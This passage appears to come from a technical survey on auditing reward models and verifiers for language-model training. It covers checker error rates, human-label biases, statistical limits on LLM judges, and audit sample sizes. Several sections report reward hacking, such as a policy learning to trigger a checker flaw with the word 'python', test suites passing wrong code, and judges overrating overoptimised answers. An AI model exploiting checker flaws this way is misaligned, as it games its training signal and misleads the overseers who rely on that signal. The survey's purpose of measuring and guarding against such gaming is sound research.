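| Fresh human labels | Anything people can judge | Minutes of work per comparison | Raters can share a bias |
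| Private benchmarks | The prompts and responses chosen for the test | Labelling once, then cheap reuse | Misses faults that appear only under optimisation |
| Trial training runs | The reward model in actual use | Several training runs, plus grading | Too few runs, or a grader that shares the reward model's errors |

Exact verifiers don't learn from preference data, so they are unlikely to share a reward model's biases. But they make other mistakes, which *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews across 58 studies. Rule-based checkers for mathematics almost never accept a wrong answer, but on average they reject 7 to 14% of correct answers, and 42 to 65% of correct answers to general science questions. Tests for code tend instead to accept wrong solutions. In one audit, a program searching for loopholes found fixes that were known to be wrong but passed the tests for 28.5%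 of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. The proof checker Lean confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the intended problem.

Many checks can only find faults. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that failing such a check is evidence that an answer is wrong, while passing it shows only that the answer has none of the faults the check covers.

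Zhang (2026) measured how incomplete tests affect training in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*. Zhang trained a coding model with 1.5 billion parameters on 250 tasks, five times with the original tests (about three per task) and five times with about 105 other tests per task. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. But the two groups differed by only 0.20 points on unseen tasks graded with the larger test set. The larger set had faults too, since Zhang could confirm a real bug in only 48% of the 2,821 answers that the original tests rewarded and the larger set rejected.

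The policy in that experiment didn't learn to produce more of the wrong answers that the weak tests accepted. When a policy can learn to trigger a checker's mistake, the damage can be much worse. In Gupta and Joshi's arithmetic experiment, the checker wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python", and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. Occasional trusted checks helped only partly. Preventing a collapse took a trusted check at every second training step, and even then the policy kept producing the trigger.

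Human labels cover far more tasks. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues used them in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) to audit four reward models built on Gemma and Llama, all trained on Skywork's v0.2 data. The researchers rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time: length, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness. Three people judged each answer pair, with 100 pairs per feature. The reward models contradicted the human majority in 39.4% of cases overall. The rate was about 15% for lists and over 50% for jargon and vagueness, which is no better than chance.

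LLM judges would have been a misleading substitute for people here. The three that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested preferred the flattering answer about 75 to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. The reward models were close to the human rate, so an audit by LLM judges would have found a fault in them that a comparison with people did not show.

Human raters also have biases. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites studies in which annotators tended to choose longer and more flattering answers. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), shared working conditions can push raters in the same direction, and checking whether they agree won't remove that bias. Expert labels are also hard to repeat. *EuroExec* (2026), which tests language models on executives' decisions, warns that other evaluators would produce different numbers and that adding newer models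 becomes impractical once the original experts are unavailable.

The work required depends on the number of labels. Gleave and Irving calculate that 100,000 comparisons, at five minutes each, would take one person more than four years of full-time work. Collecting about a thousand is manageable. For *Alignment Tampering* (2026), researchers recruited 20 people online to judge the answers to 50 prompts each.

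A private benchmark lets a team reuse its labels and protects them from leakage. However, an evaluator that does well on the benchmark's fixed responses can fail on new ones. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. Another verifier was far more accurate than a rule-based checker on a fixed test, but using it as the reward improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points. A team can reduce this problem by regularly adding responses from its current policy to the benchmark.

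Trial training runs test the reward model on responses that the policy learns to produce. They need enough repetitions to separate a real effect from luck. Afrin and Shihab ran three pairs of training runs, with one run in each pair using prompts that judges disagreed on and the other using random prompts. A separate judge scored the disagreement runs higher by 0.035, 0.033 and 0.002. The 95% confidence interval for the average difference runs from −0.023 to 0.069, so the experiment can't show whether choosing prompts by disagreement helps.

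The grader's independence matters as much as the number of runs. Eisenstein and colleagues point to earlier work that trained two reward models on separate halves of the preference data, then used one to train the policy and the other to grade it. Because both came from base models with the same pretraining data, the grader may have missed some of the overoptimisation. A stronger grader isn't necessarily safer. Gupta and Joshi describe policies trained against judges that reason at length. The "gold" judge meant to check these policies also overrated their answers.

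### How far a judge can stretch true labels

A team might hope to collect a few true labels and let an LLM judge do the rest. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove a limit on how much this can save. The task is to estimate how often a language model is right. A standard method corrects the judge's average with a small labelled sample:

estimate = judge's average on many answers + average of (true label − judge's verdict) on the labelled answers

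The best version of this method gives the judge's verdicts a weight that depends on how informative they are. If ρ is the correlation between verdicts and true labels, and verdicts are unlimited, each true label is worth as much as

1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels without the judge. For right-or-wrong labels on randomly chosen answers, no other unbiased method does better.

Suppose the model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the judge correctly grades 90% of both the correct and the wrong answers. It catches 90 of the 100 wrong answers but also rejects 90 correct ones, so half of its rejections are mistaken. Here ρ² is 0.39 and the factor is 1.64, which means that 610 true labels with the judge give as precise an estimate as 1,000 without it. Dorner and colleagues prove that ρ² can't exceed 0.5 if the judge's accuracy is at least 50% but no higher than that of the model it grades. The factor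 is then at most 2, so the judge can at most halve the number of true labels needed.

The proof treats the judge as a black box, so the limit also applies to a panel's majority vote or a group of crowdworkers. It doesn't apply when judging is much easier than answering. A judge that makes a quarter as many mistakes as the model could in principle reduce the need for labels by a factor of up to 8. In tests on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, right-or-wrong verdicts reduced that need by more than a factor of 2 only when leading models judged a much weaker one. The limit depends on the relative accuracy of judge and model, so although many current models are stronger than those in the study, it still applies when a new model is at least as good as its judge.

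### A small audit for a shared bias

Suppose a panel of reward models prefers the longer of two equally informative answers in 55% of pairs, while people prefer it in 50%. To detect this 5-point bias, a team collects a human label for each pair and compares it with the panel's majority verdict. A pair counts as +1 if only the panel prefers the longer answer, −1 if only the person does, and 0 if they agree. The average is the bias. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, the team needs

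n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (disagreement rate − 0.05²) / 0.05²

pairs, where the disagreement rate is the share of pairs on which panel and person differ. The team can reduce this number by also running the panel on many unlabelled pairs and applying the correction method above:

| Disagreement with people | Labelled pairs needed | With many unlabelled pairs as well |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 460 | 400 |
| 20% | 620 | 500 |
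| 39% | 1,230 | 750 |

The last row uses the overall rate from Bharadwaj and colleagues, who used 100 pairs per feature. At that rate, the simple comparison with 100 pairs would reliably detect only a bias of about 17 points or more. Testing five features instead of one, with a stricter threshold to limit false alarms, raises the number of pairs needed per feature from 1,230 to about 1,830.

Labelling mistakes can hide the panel's bias toward longer answers. If people really prefer the longer answer in 30% of pairs and the panel does in 35%, random mistakes in a tenth of the human labels raise the measured human rate to 34%, so the bias appears to be 1 point instead of 5. Taking the majority of three labels per pair raises the measured bias to about 4 points, if the mistakes are independent. For 1,230 pairs, this requires 3,690 labels, or about 300 hours at five minutes each.

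Such an audit finds only the bias it tests for. The pairs should include answers from a policy trained against the panel, because shared errors are likely to be most common in those answers. Several teams could split the cost, since the same human labels can test any number of reward models as long as nobody trains on them.
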